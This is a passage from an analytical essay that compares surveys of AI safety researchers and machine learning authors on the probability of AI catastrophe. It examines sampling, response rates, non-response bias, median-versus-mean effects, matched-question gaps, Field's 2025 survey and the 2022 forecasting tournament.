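The choice of whom to include affects the results. Bensinger had planned to survey only technical researchers, but added strategy researchers and Open Philanthropy at the suggestion of Rohin Shah, who commented on his draft. Without the strategy researchers, the share who gave more than 10 percent on the research question would have been 67 percent instead of the 58 percent reported earlier. That difference comes from only four people.

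No survey has defined safety researchers by their publications. Doing so would probably lower the group's median risk estimate, because it would add people whose work is unrelated to catastrophe.

### Safety researchers among the machine learning authors

The two groups overlap, because some safety researchers publish at NeurIPS, ICML and the other surveyed venues, so AI Impacts invites them too. AI Impacts thinks they are probably more likely than other researchers to accept. Many of them know and like the survey, and a handful wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

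AI Impacts argues that too few safety researchers answered its survey to matter. As a rough upper limit, it uses the 10.3 percent of respondents in 2023 who said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That would be nearly 290 people, more than the number of responses all the safety-community surveys received in total. The true number is presumably much smaller, since people can be strongly interested in the subject without working on it.

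Even so, it is worth removing all 10.3 percent to see what happens. Assume that every one of them gave a high answer. In 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. Without the interested group, the share would be

(57.8 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3) = 53 percent

This is still more than half, so the median would be at least 5 percent. The 10 percent median from December 2024 is less secure. In that round, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the three direct questions combined. If the interested group was equally large and all of its members again gave high answers, removing it would leave 45 percent, and the median would fall below 10 percent.

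However, removing all safety researchers from the machine learning sample goes too far. A safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS is a machine learning author, and a perfect sample would include such people in their true proportion, so only their overrepresentation is an error.

### The people at the 2026 summit

The main criticism of the summit survey is about who was invited. The commenter who complained of an echo chamber estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers replied that it was fair to describe an event about existential risk as strongly selected.

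Another commenter objected that this missed the point, because several groups take existential risk seriously without belonging to the circle that the summit draws on. The commenter listed five:

- people close to MIRI
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- machine learning academics
- researchers who study safety as a problem of many AI systems and of politics
- people who share the outlook of Anthropic, which the commenter described as more favourable to racing ahead

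An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The organiser's broader defence was that the results show a wide range of views, and the answers did range from 5 to 95 percent. But a sample can include the full range of opinion and still have the wrong proportion of people holding each view.

Including the missing groups could move the median in either direction. MIRI's staff were pessimistic in Bensinger's survey, so more people from MIRI would probably raise it, and more campaigners for a pause presumably would too. Machine learning academics would probably lower it. The median might therefore stay near 25 percent with a more balanced guest list, but the estimate of 30 percent coverage is one person's impression and can't be used to check this.

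The same critic also objected to calling the whole group "AI safety leaders", because any gathering of that size includes too many people of differing seniority. This objection affects how to describe the sample more than it affects the comparison with machine learning researchers, few of whom are leaders either.

### Response rates

The surveys of safety researchers that reported a response rate did much better than the surveys of machine learning researchers.

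| Survey | People contacted | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2019 (another team) | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Not stated | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Not stated | 4,260 analysed | 4% |
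| 2026 summit | Not stated | 59 published | Unknown |

The 2023 figure counts only working email addresses and everyone who answered at least one question. The 4 percent for the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues comes from AI Impacts, which was then defending its own methods against a rival's. The summit's organisers published no attendance figure.

A response rate of 10 or 15 percent is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, but the expected rate was about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

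For a mean, the error from non-response is

error = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

If respondents' answers are on average 10 points higher than non-respondents' would have been, the survey's mean is 6.2 points too high at a response rate of 38 percent, 8.5 points at 15 percent and 9.6 points at 4 percent. Raising the response rate from 4 to 38 percent removes only about a third of the error. The difference in views between respondents and non-respondents matters more than the response rate and is harder to measure.

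### Who answers AI Impacts' survey

Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI risk are more likely to respond. A commenter under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. AI Impacts has several kinds of evidence against such a response bias.

The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients who didn't know the survey covered extinction could not decline for that reason. The invitation did include some of the authors' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so a curious or well-informed recipient could infer that it did. In 2022, Grace sent versions with different combinations of logos, including MIRI's and none at all, and each drew a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before the later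 reminders. She does not call this a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

AI Impacts also pays respondents. In 2023 it offered $50 to a pilot group of 5 percent of the addresses and nothing to another 5 percent. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. Fifty dollars for about 16 minutes gives people a reason to take part even if they have no interest in the subject, and such people are otherwise the most likely to ignore a survey like this.

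In 2023, 95 percent of respondents finished the survey. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5 percent even if the people who left, and a further 5 percent who skipped the question, were the least worried of all. This leaves out another 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them would have given less than 5 percent on the HLMI question, the share who gave at least 5 percent would drop from 58 to 49 percent, and the median would fall just below 5 percent. That assumption is very pessimistic, because they could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentions extinction.

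The argument is weaker for the 2022 round because 27 percent of respondents did not finish the survey, and the direct questions about extinction come late in it.

Finally, Grace and colleagues directly compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about them.

| Group | How well represented among respondents | Opinion of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
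| Industry researchers | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave at least 5% on the HLMI question, compared with 58% of everyone |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median of 10% among those with a first degree from Asia, 5% for Europe and North America |

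Correcting for these differences would barely change the result. Women made up only about one in ten of the people invited. The underrepresentation of researchers in Asia makes the published estimates slightly too low, whereas critics suspect they are too high. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little thought and so had no strong reason to seek out the survey.

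### What the evidence cannot exclude

Researchers' sex, region, citations and employer are easier to look up than their opinions about extinction. Two men of the same age at the same university, with equally many citations, can hold opposite views on the danger. If only the worried one answers the survey, no comparison of public records will reveal the resulting bias. The comparison therefore rules out bias linked to the characteristics Grace and colleagues checked, but not bias among researchers who share those characteristics.

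Some people refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich declined the 2023 survey because of its questions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, but only 12 out of tens of thousands did so. Two of them objected to what they thought such research leads to, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people are far too few to estimate anything, and people who say they have no time could also lack interest in the risk. AI Impacts suggests a better test: paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. It has not yet reported the results of such a test.

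The bias could also go the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

Some researchers are also never invited. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team believes researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, are probably under-represented because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Even a 100% response rate would not correct this. Industry researchers who are invited are also less likely to respond.

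Those missing researchers may well think differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would start to improve themselves at explosive speed, but 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews give no extinction probabilities, and 25 people are too few to represent an industry. In AI Impacts' 2023 data, industry and academia had the same median, but "industry" there covers every company whose staff publish, not only the few at the frontier.

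Bensinger invited people at OpenAI and DeepMind, so his sample probably contains a larger share of frontier company staff than AI Impacts' does. Part of any difference between the two samples' estimates could therefore come from where respondents work.

### If worried researchers answer more often

How much would non-response have to distort the December 2024 results before they changed in a way that matters? Take 100 respondents in the proportions that Portfolio reports, with 51 who gave at least 10 percent and 49 who gave less. Suppose that people in the higher group are *r* times as likely to answer the survey as people in the lower group. To recover the true proportions, divide the 51 by *r*:

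true share = (51 / r) / (51 / r + 49)

With *r* at 1.5, the 51 shrink to 34, and 34 / (34 + 49) is 41 percent.

| r | True share who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.8 (worried people answer less often) | 57% |
| 1 (no bias) | 51% |
| 1.04 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 41% |
| 2 | 34% |

The median falls below 10 percent if *r* exceeds 51/49, or about 1.04. At an overall response rate of 10 percent, *r* reaches that value when 10.2 percent of worried researchers and 9.8 percent of the others answer. AI Impacts has made no check that could detect so small a difference, so the doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent deserves little weight. The share of machine learning researchers who would give at least 10 percent is a better guide, because it is still a third even at *r* = 2.

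The rise since 2023 may also reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in opinion. In 2023, about 47 percent of answers to the three direct questions were at least 10 percent. If opinions had stayed the same but worried researchers had become about 1.2 times as likely to answer, relative to the others, as they were in 2023, that share would still have risen to 51 percent. The response rate fell by a third between the rounds, so the mix of respondents quite possibly changed.

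The older median of 5 percent is more robust. On the HLMI question in 2023, 57.8 percent gave at least 5 percent, so the true median would be below 5 only if that group were more than 1.37 (57.8/42.2) times as likely to answer as everyone else. Response rates can differ this much, as the figures for industry show. But industry researchers know they are busy before they open the email, whereas most people have no reason to connect a vague invitation with extinction. An *r* of 1.37 therefore seems unlikely, though it seems more likely in 2024 than in 2016, because many researchers have since taken the survey or read about it.

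### The 73 people who did not answer Bensinger

In Bensinger's survey, 73 of about 117 people did not respond. If all 73 would have given the same answer, that answer would be the median, because they are a majority. The true median could therefore be anything from 0 to 99 percent.

The same is true of every survey in which fewer than half respond, including every AI Impacts round with a published response rate. The survey by Clarke and colleagues is a narrow exception, because 75 people responded and 60 did not. If all 60 non-respondents had been certain that no catastrophe would happen, the median of all 135 would be the eighth-lowest of the 75 answers, assuming that every respondent answered the question.

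Assuming that the 73 non-respondents resemble some part of the group that answered is milder than assuming that they all think alike. When two groups are combined, the median lies between their separate medians. The 22 respondents who named an employer other than MIRI had medians of 10 percent on the research question and 26 percent on the misalignment question. If the non-respondents resemble them, the true median is between 10 and 20 percent on the research question and between 26 and 30 percent on the misalignment question. If they instead resemble the 17 who named no employer, whose median on the misalignment question was 35 percent, the true median on that question is between 30 and 35 percent.

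The other approach uses *r* again. *Existential risk from AI survey results* prints the exact answers of 27 of the 44 respondents, and their median on the research question is 20 percent, the same as for the whole group. Suppose that people who gave more than 20 percent were *r* times as likely to answer the survey as the rest. Each answer of 20 percent or less then has to count *r* times.

| r | Median of the 27 answers, research question |
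|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 10% |

The misalignment question is harder to test this way because people with high estimates left more comments and so appear more often among the 27. Their median is 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for all 44 respondents. If people above 30 percent were twice as likely to answer, correcting for that would lower the median of the 27 by a quarter, to 30 percent. The same proportional drop would lower the median for all 44 from 30 percent to about 22. Bensinger released a spreadsheet with every answer, so anyone can repeat the calculation on the full set.

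Lack of time does not seem to have kept many people from responding. Some recipients had three weeks and others less than two, but their response rates were almost the same, between 28 and 30 percent, counting only respondents who named an employer. These rates don't show whether the 73 people who did not respond were less worried than those who did, more worried, or tired of surveys.

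## Calculating the matched gap

The familiar comparison is between a median estimate of 30 percent among safety researchers and one of 5 percent among machine learning researchers. The gap is 25 percentage points, a factor of six in probability, or a factor of about eight in odds. It helps to understand how these measures differ before comparing better-matched pairs.

### Three measures of a gap

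The *difference* is the higher probability minus the lower, in percentage points. The *ratio* is the higher probability divided by the lower. The *odds ratio* divides odds instead of probabilities, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For the headline pair:

difference = 30 − 5 = 25 points

ratio = 30 / 5 = 6

odds ratio = (30 / 70) / (5 / 95) = 0.429 / 0.053 ≈ 8.1

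The difference in percentage points is useful for estimating how much harm to expect, but it hides disagreement about small risks. Estimates of 0.1 and 1 percent differ by only 0.9 points, although one is ten times the other. Estimates of 50 and 51 percent differ by 1 point, and hardly anyone would call that a disagreement.

The ratio shows the disagreement about small risks, but it has a maximum that falls as the lower estimate rises. If machine learning researchers gave a median of 50 percent, another group's median could be at most twice as high. The ratio also depends on which outcome we count. The two groups differ by a factor of six on the chance of catastrophe but only 1.4 on the chance of avoiding one (95 against 70 percent).

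The odds ratio has no ceiling, and it is 8.1 whether we count catastrophes or their absence. It also measures how much evidence it would take to move from one estimate to the other. A person who starts at 5 percent should move to 30 percent after learning something 8.1 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Readers may wrongly take 8.1 to mean "eight times as probable". The odds ratio can also make a trivial disagreement look large when both estimates are close to certainty. For example, estimates of 98 and 99.8 percent have an odds ratio of about 10.

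### The closest pairs

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a median of 30 percent for Bensinger's misalignment question. The AI Impacts question closest to it in wording is the control question, which had a median of 10 percent in the closest round in time, 2022, about 13 months later. The difference is 20 percentage points, the ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is about 3.9.

Using the control question instead of the general question thus halves the headline ratio, while the safety researchers' answers stay the same. If the control question drew higher answers because it names a specific way for things to go wrong, Bensinger's question may have too, since it also names one. The control question therefore seems a fairer comparison for Bensinger's than the general question, which doesn't.

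The 2026 summit survey had a median of 25 percent. The nearest round in time was 14 months earlier, in December 2024, and Portfolio reports its median for the general question as 10 percent. The difference is 15 percentage points, the ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 3.

The 100-year question matches the summit survey's wording better, because both have a time limit. AI Impacts reports a 2023 median of 5 percent for this question, which gives a difference of 20 points, a ratio of 5 and an odds ratio of 6.3. So the ratio for the same 59 safety researchers is either 2.5 or 5, depending on which of two similar questions we compare with their answers.

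The smallest gap comes from the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues. Their respondents gave a median of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, compared with 5 percent on the general question in 2022. The difference is 5 percentage points, the ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.1.

Conjecture's staff survey, which reused AI Impacts' wording, has by far the widest gaps. On loss of control, its median was 70 percent, compared with 10 percent among machine learning researchers in 2023, a ratio of 7 and an odds ratio of 21. On AI risk from any cause, its median was 80 percent, compared with 5 percent, a ratio of 16 and an odds ratio of 76. The range at the end of this section excludes these two pairs because the survey covered only one company's staff.

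### Why a median can suddenly double

Suppose that 100 researchers each answer either 5 or 10 percent. If 49 of them say 10, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 7.45 percent. If two people then switch from 5 to 10, the median doubles to 10 percent, while the mean rises only to 7.55 percent.

Real answers vary more, but many are 5 or 10 percent, with few in between. The median therefore tends to stay at 5 percent until more than half of respondents answer at least 10 percent, then jump to 10. Across the three direct questions, the share answering at least 10 percent was about 47 percent in 2023, when the figures from Grace and colleagues are weighted by the number of answers, and 51 percent in December 2024.

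A rise of about four points is probably too large to be due to chance, given 2,637 answers in the earlier round and 1,489 in the later one. But a change in who answered could have caused it.

A median can also stay the same when opinion changes considerably. On the HLMI question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023, more than twice the later rise on the direct questions, but the median did not change. If a few more people had answered 10 percent in 2022, the median would have been 10 percent that year and would have halved by 2023.

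The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the 100-year question in December 2024. In 2023, 41 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on that question. If that share rose by four points, as it did for the three questions together, it reached about 45 percent. This is less than half, so the median would probably have stayed at 5 percent while the median for the general question doubled. The summit survey's ratio of 5 would then still hold for the question that matches it best.

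One way around the problem is to compare the shares of each group who gave at least some fixed probability. The summit median was 25 percent, so at least half of those respondents gave 25 percent or more. Portfolio reports that 26 percent of machine learning researchers did so in December 2024. At least three-quarters of the summit respondents gave 10 percent or more, since the lower quartile was 14 percent, compared with 51 percent of machine learning researchers. High estimates are roughly twice as common among the safety researchers, and a few people changing their answers from 5 to 10 percent would hardly affect that result.

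### The gap between the means

The mean was 34.1 percent in the summit survey and 18.3 percent for the general question in December 2024. The ratio of the means is about 1.9, compared with 2.5 for the medians. For Bensinger's misalignment question and the 2022 control question, the means are about 40 and 20.5 percent, a ratio of about 2, compared with 3 for the medians. For Clarke and colleagues and the 2022 general question, the ratio is 1.5 for the means and 2 for the medians.

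It would be easy to conclude that the groups are closer on average than their medians suggest. But in percentage points, the gaps barely change:

| Pair | Difference between medians | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|
| Summit survey and general question, December 2024 | 15 points | 15.8 points |
| Bensinger, misalignment question, and control question, 2022 | 20 points | about 19.5 points |
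| Clarke and colleagues and general question, 2022 | 5 points | 7.3 points |

Very high answers raise the mean above the median by similar amounts in both groups, 9.1 points in the summit survey and 8.3 points on the general question. Adding about the same number to the medians, 25 and 10, leaves the difference between them almost unchanged but reduces their ratio.

Those high answers strongly affect the machine learning mean. For illustration, suppose that in December 2024 the 49 percent of respondents who gave less than 10 percent averaged 3 percent, and that the 25 percent who gave at least 10 but less than 25 percent averaged 13 percent. The remaining 26 percent would have to average about 52 percent to produce the combined mean of 18.2 percent, and their answers would account for roughly three-quarters of that mean.

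A group whose answers centre on the middle of the scale has no such skew, because its answers can spread in both directions. Kestin and Soares found a mean of 50.5 percent before their Harvard event, almost the same as the median of about 50. Comparing these answers with those to the general question in 2023 by mean instead of median reduces the ratio from 10 to about 3 and the difference from 45 points to about 34.

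When the ratio of medians and the ratio of means disagree, as they do in all these pairs, it is safer to quote both.

### The effect of the survey dates

No pair of surveys took place at the same time, and the choice of machine learning round can affect the ratio more than the choice of question. The summit survey's median is 5 times the machine learning median on the general question in 2023, but 2.5 times the median on the same question in December 2024. The ratio of means falls much less, from 2.1 to 1.9. Most of the apparent effect of the date comes from the jump in the machine learning median from 5% to 10%.

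Machine learning researchers may have become more worried since that round. Their mean answer to the general question rose by 2.1 percentage points in the 14 months before it, and another 14 months passed before the summit survey. If the mean rose by the same amount again, it was about 20.4 percent in February 2026, and the ratio of means was 1.7 instead of 1.9. Two rounds with different response rates are a poor basis for a forecast, but they suggest that a 14-month difference between surveys matters little unless opinion has started to change faster.

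In the two older pairs, the safety researchers answered first, in August 2020 and May 2021. The machine learning researchers answered in the summer of 2022. Surveying safety researchers in 2022 would have shown a wider gap if they had grown more worried by then, or a narrower one if they had grown less worried.

There is no good way to correct for this, because nobody has repeated a survey of safety researchers with the same question and a similar sample. The medians of 10 percent in 2020, 30 percent in 2021 and 25 percent in 2026 do not form a trend, because the questions and invitation lists changed as well.

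### How precise the medians are

Medians from a few dozen people also vary by chance, and we can estimate roughly how much. If safety researchers were drawn at random from a large population, each would have an even chance of being above or below the population's median, like a coin toss. In 59 tosses, the number of heads falls between 22 and 37 about 96 percent of the time. So if we rank 59 answers from lowest to highest, the population's median should lie between the 22nd and the 38th, with about the same confidence.

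For *n* answers, the ranks are approximately

lower rank = n/2 − √n

upper rank = n/2 + √n + 1

rounded towards the middle where they are not whole numbers.

| Safety survey | Answers | Median | Ranks for an interval of about 95% | What is known about the answers at those ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 summit | 59 | 25% | 22nd to 38th | Lower end between 14% and 25%, upper end between 25% and 50% |
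| Bensinger, misalignment question | 44 | 30% | 16th to 29th | Lower end between 10% and 30%, upper end between 30% and 50% |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 | 10% | 29th to 47th | The published median and mean do not fix either end |

The limits for the summit survey come from its quartiles. If the answers between the quartiles and the median are evenly spaced, the interval runs from about 19 to 38 percent. The limits for Bensinger's survey come from the median and the individual answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. Conjecture is missing from the table because it surveyed its own staff, so its 22 answers are not a sample of a larger population.

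The interval for the summit median goes no lower than 14 percent, which is still above the machine learning researchers' 10 percent. For Bensinger's survey, the lower end could in the extreme case be 10 percent, the same as the median for the control question. The means give a more precise result for the summit. Its answers have a standard deviation of 24.2 points, so the 95 percent interval for the mean runs from about 28 to 40 percent. Dividing both ends by 18.3 gives a ratio of 1.5 to 2.2. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to account for the whole gap.

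The machine learning medians are less certain than their large samples suggest, because the answers jump from 5 to 10 percent close to the midpoint. In December 2024, the share who gave at least 10 percent was 51 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A second random sample of the same size could easily put that share at 49 percent, which would make the combined median 5 percent instead of 10. The control question in 2022 had only 162 answers, so its median of 10 percent is even less certain.

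All these intervals assume random samples. None of the safety surveys drew people at random, so the intervals leave out errors from invitation lists and non-response.

### The range of the matched gap

The table lists the headline pair and the six other pairs. "Earlier" and "later" mean that the safety survey came before or after the machine learning round.

| Safety survey and machine learning question | Medians | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio | Ratio of means | Mismatch that remains |
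|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline: Bensinger, misalignment, and general question, 2023 | 30% and 5% | 25 points | 6 | 8.1 | 2.5 | Wider event, narrower cause; 29 months earlier |
| Bensinger, misalignment, and control question, 2022 | 30% and 10% | 20 points | 3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | Wider event; 13 months earlier |
| Summit and general question, December 2024 | 25% and 10% | 15 points | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | Causes other than AI count, but only until 2100; 14 months later |
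| Summit and 100-year question, 2023 | 25% and 5% | 20 points | 5 | 6.3 | 2.4 | Causes other than AI count; 28 months later |
| Clarke and colleagues and general question, 2022 | 10% and 5% | 5 points | 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | Wider event; 22 months earlier |
| Conjecture, loss of control, and control question, 2023 | 70% and 10% | 60 points | 7 | 21 | 3.0 | Staff of one company; 6 months earlier |
| Conjecture, any AI cause, and general question, 2023 | 80% and 5% | 75 points | 16 | 76 | 4.4 | Staff of one company; 6 months earlier |

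Excluding the headline pair and the two Conjecture pairs, the matched gap is 5 to 20 percentage points. The ratio is 2 to 5 for the medians and 1.5 to 2.4 for the means. The highest ratio, 5, depends on a machine learning median that would be twice as high if another 9 percent of respondents had answered 10 instead of 5. The means for the same pair differ by a factor of 2.4, and the summit respondents were about twice as likely as machine learning researchers to give an estimate of at least 25 percent. A factor of about two is therefore the best single estimate. The difference in question wording makes it more likely to be too high than too low, because the safety researchers mostly answered the broader question.

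## Studies that put the same question to both groups

Each of the matched pairs above compares two surveys with different organisers, and except in Conjecture's pair, the surveys were at least 13 months apart. Sending one questionnaire to both groups at the same time removes the differences in wording and date. As an invented example, suppose the medians on a narrow definition of catastrophe would be 10 percent for safety researchers and 5 percent for machine learning researchers, and a broad definition raises everyone's answer by half. If only the safety researchers see the broad definition, the medians become 15 and 5 percent, and the ratio rises from 2 to 3. If both groups see it, the medians become 15 and 7.5 percent, and the ratio is still 2. The comparison therefore doesn't require knowing the size of the effect, which is unknown for most of the differences in wording.

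Asking both groups the same question does not correct for who responds. It removes the effect of wording from the comparison only if the wording multiplies both groups' estimates by the same factor, which researchers can check by giving different wordings to random halves of each group. We found no published study that asks both groups for a probability of extinction, corrects for who responds, and tests the wording this way, though a few studies do some of these things.

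### Machine learning authors who had thought about the subject

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to AI Impacts, the five possible answers ranged from not remembering having thought about it to calling it a particular interest. Grace and colleagues compare the 621 people who chose one of the two lowest answers with the 1,113 who chose one of the two highest.

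Most of the second group were not specialists. The second-highest answer required only that a person had thought about the subject enough to have their own views. About 286 people, or 10.3 percent of respondents, called the subject a particular interest. They made up a quarter of the group, and the paper does not give their estimates separately.

| Result in 2023 | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
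|---|---|---|
| Median for extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 9% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 5% | 5% |
| Share who gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, as printed | 34% | 71% |
| Share who gave an extremely good outcome more than 10%, as printed | 68% | 41% |

The printed 71 percent cannot be correct. If 71 percent of a group answered more than 10 percent, the group's median must be above 10 percent, but the paper gives it as 5. The printed 41 percent is too low, because the same group's median for extremely good outcomes was 15 percent, which means that at least half the group answered more than 10 percent. The two figures were most likely swapped.

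The results for the whole sample support this. Of the 2,704 people who answered the HLMI question, 38 percent, or about 1,028, gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10 percent. The printed shares would account for nearly all of them:

0.34 × 621 + 0.71 × 1,113 ≈ 1,001

That leaves about 27 people with high estimates among the roughly 970 who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. A share under 3 percent is hard to believe for this middle group when the shares on either side were 34 and 71 percent. If the 71 should be 41, the two outer groups account for about 667 of the people with high estimates, and the middle group's share is 37 percent, between 34 and 41. (This assumes that "more than 10 percent" in the table should read "at least 10 percent", a slip the paper also makes elsewhere.) The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can check which figure is right.

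The printed figures suggest that people who had thought a lot were twice as likely to give a high estimate, so Grace and colleagues call the difference substantial. But the corrected shares are 41 and 34 percent.

The two groups also differ less on the direct questions than their medians of 9 and 5 percent suggest. Since the median among people who had thought a lot was 9 percent, at most half of them answered 10 percent or higher. Across all respondents, the share was about 47 percent. If the people who had thought a lot made up about 41 percent of those who answered, as on the HLMI question, then at least 45 percent of everyone else must have answered 10 percent or higher, so the two groups' shares differ by at most five points.

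Machine learning authors who have thought a lot about advanced AI give slightly higher estimates than those who have not.

### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

A survey that did include safety researchers as a separate group is the one by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Severin Field ran it during a fellowship at ERA, an AI safety programme in Cambridge, and wanted to know which beliefs lie behind high and low estimates of the risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.)

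He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10 percent). Most people on his list had published papers at NeurIPS, and he added around 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship. Both groups answered the same questions, but a fellow is presumably more likely to answer another fellow than a NeurIPS author is to answer a stranger.

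Field reports that safety researchers made up 9.3 percent of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111 people, but the real number was probably lower. His published percentages for the four types of occupation fit a total of 86 people exactly, eight of them safety researchers. The safety researchers' average scores on his nine statements are also all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7), as they would be if seven people had answered.

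The survey yields no probabilities. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short text. These are some of the averages from before the reading:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
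| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Even with a sample of only seven people, the groups clearly differ on whether the risks are overstated. The difference from academics is 1.7 points, about three and a half times its standard error. The difference on whether researchers should be concerned at all is 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. Industry respondents were slightly less inclined than the other groups to think that safety work wastes time.

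These results can't be converted into a ratio of probabilities, because whether a risk is "overstated" depends on whose statements a respondent has in mind. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could reasonably agree that the risk is overstated after reading an estimate of 99 percent. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

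### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field also tested how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each idea or had heard only its name.

| Concept | Meaning | Share barely familiar or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
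| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for sorting cases into classes | 2% |
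| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A family of models for variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |

The fourth machine learning item was "machine learning algorithms", which everyone knew.

The abstract of Field's paper understates how many respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the share at 21 percent, but in the results this is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it. Some respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from their own field. Among the academics, 26 percent were barely familiar or unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, compared with 70 percent for instrumental convergence.

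People who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. The largest contrast Field reports is on whether a badly behaved AI can always be switched off. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that it can, compared with 41 percent of the others.

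Part of that contrast comes from the safety researchers. About 26 people knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, and 15 percent of them, or four people, agreed with the statement. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was only 1.29. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21 percent. That is still half the figure for people who did not know the concept, but the groups are tiny.

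Each respondent then read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, one of them by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little for Field to conclude that the texts had any effect. Only 87 people got past this stage. A few minutes of reading evidently does not make a typical machine learning researcher answer like a safety researcher, though this is a weak test of how years of work on the subject might change someone's answers.

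### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the "1 in X" experiment. The institute asked specialists in several fields and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 15 experts on existential risk in general, and 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats.

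| Group | Median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1% to 0.75% |

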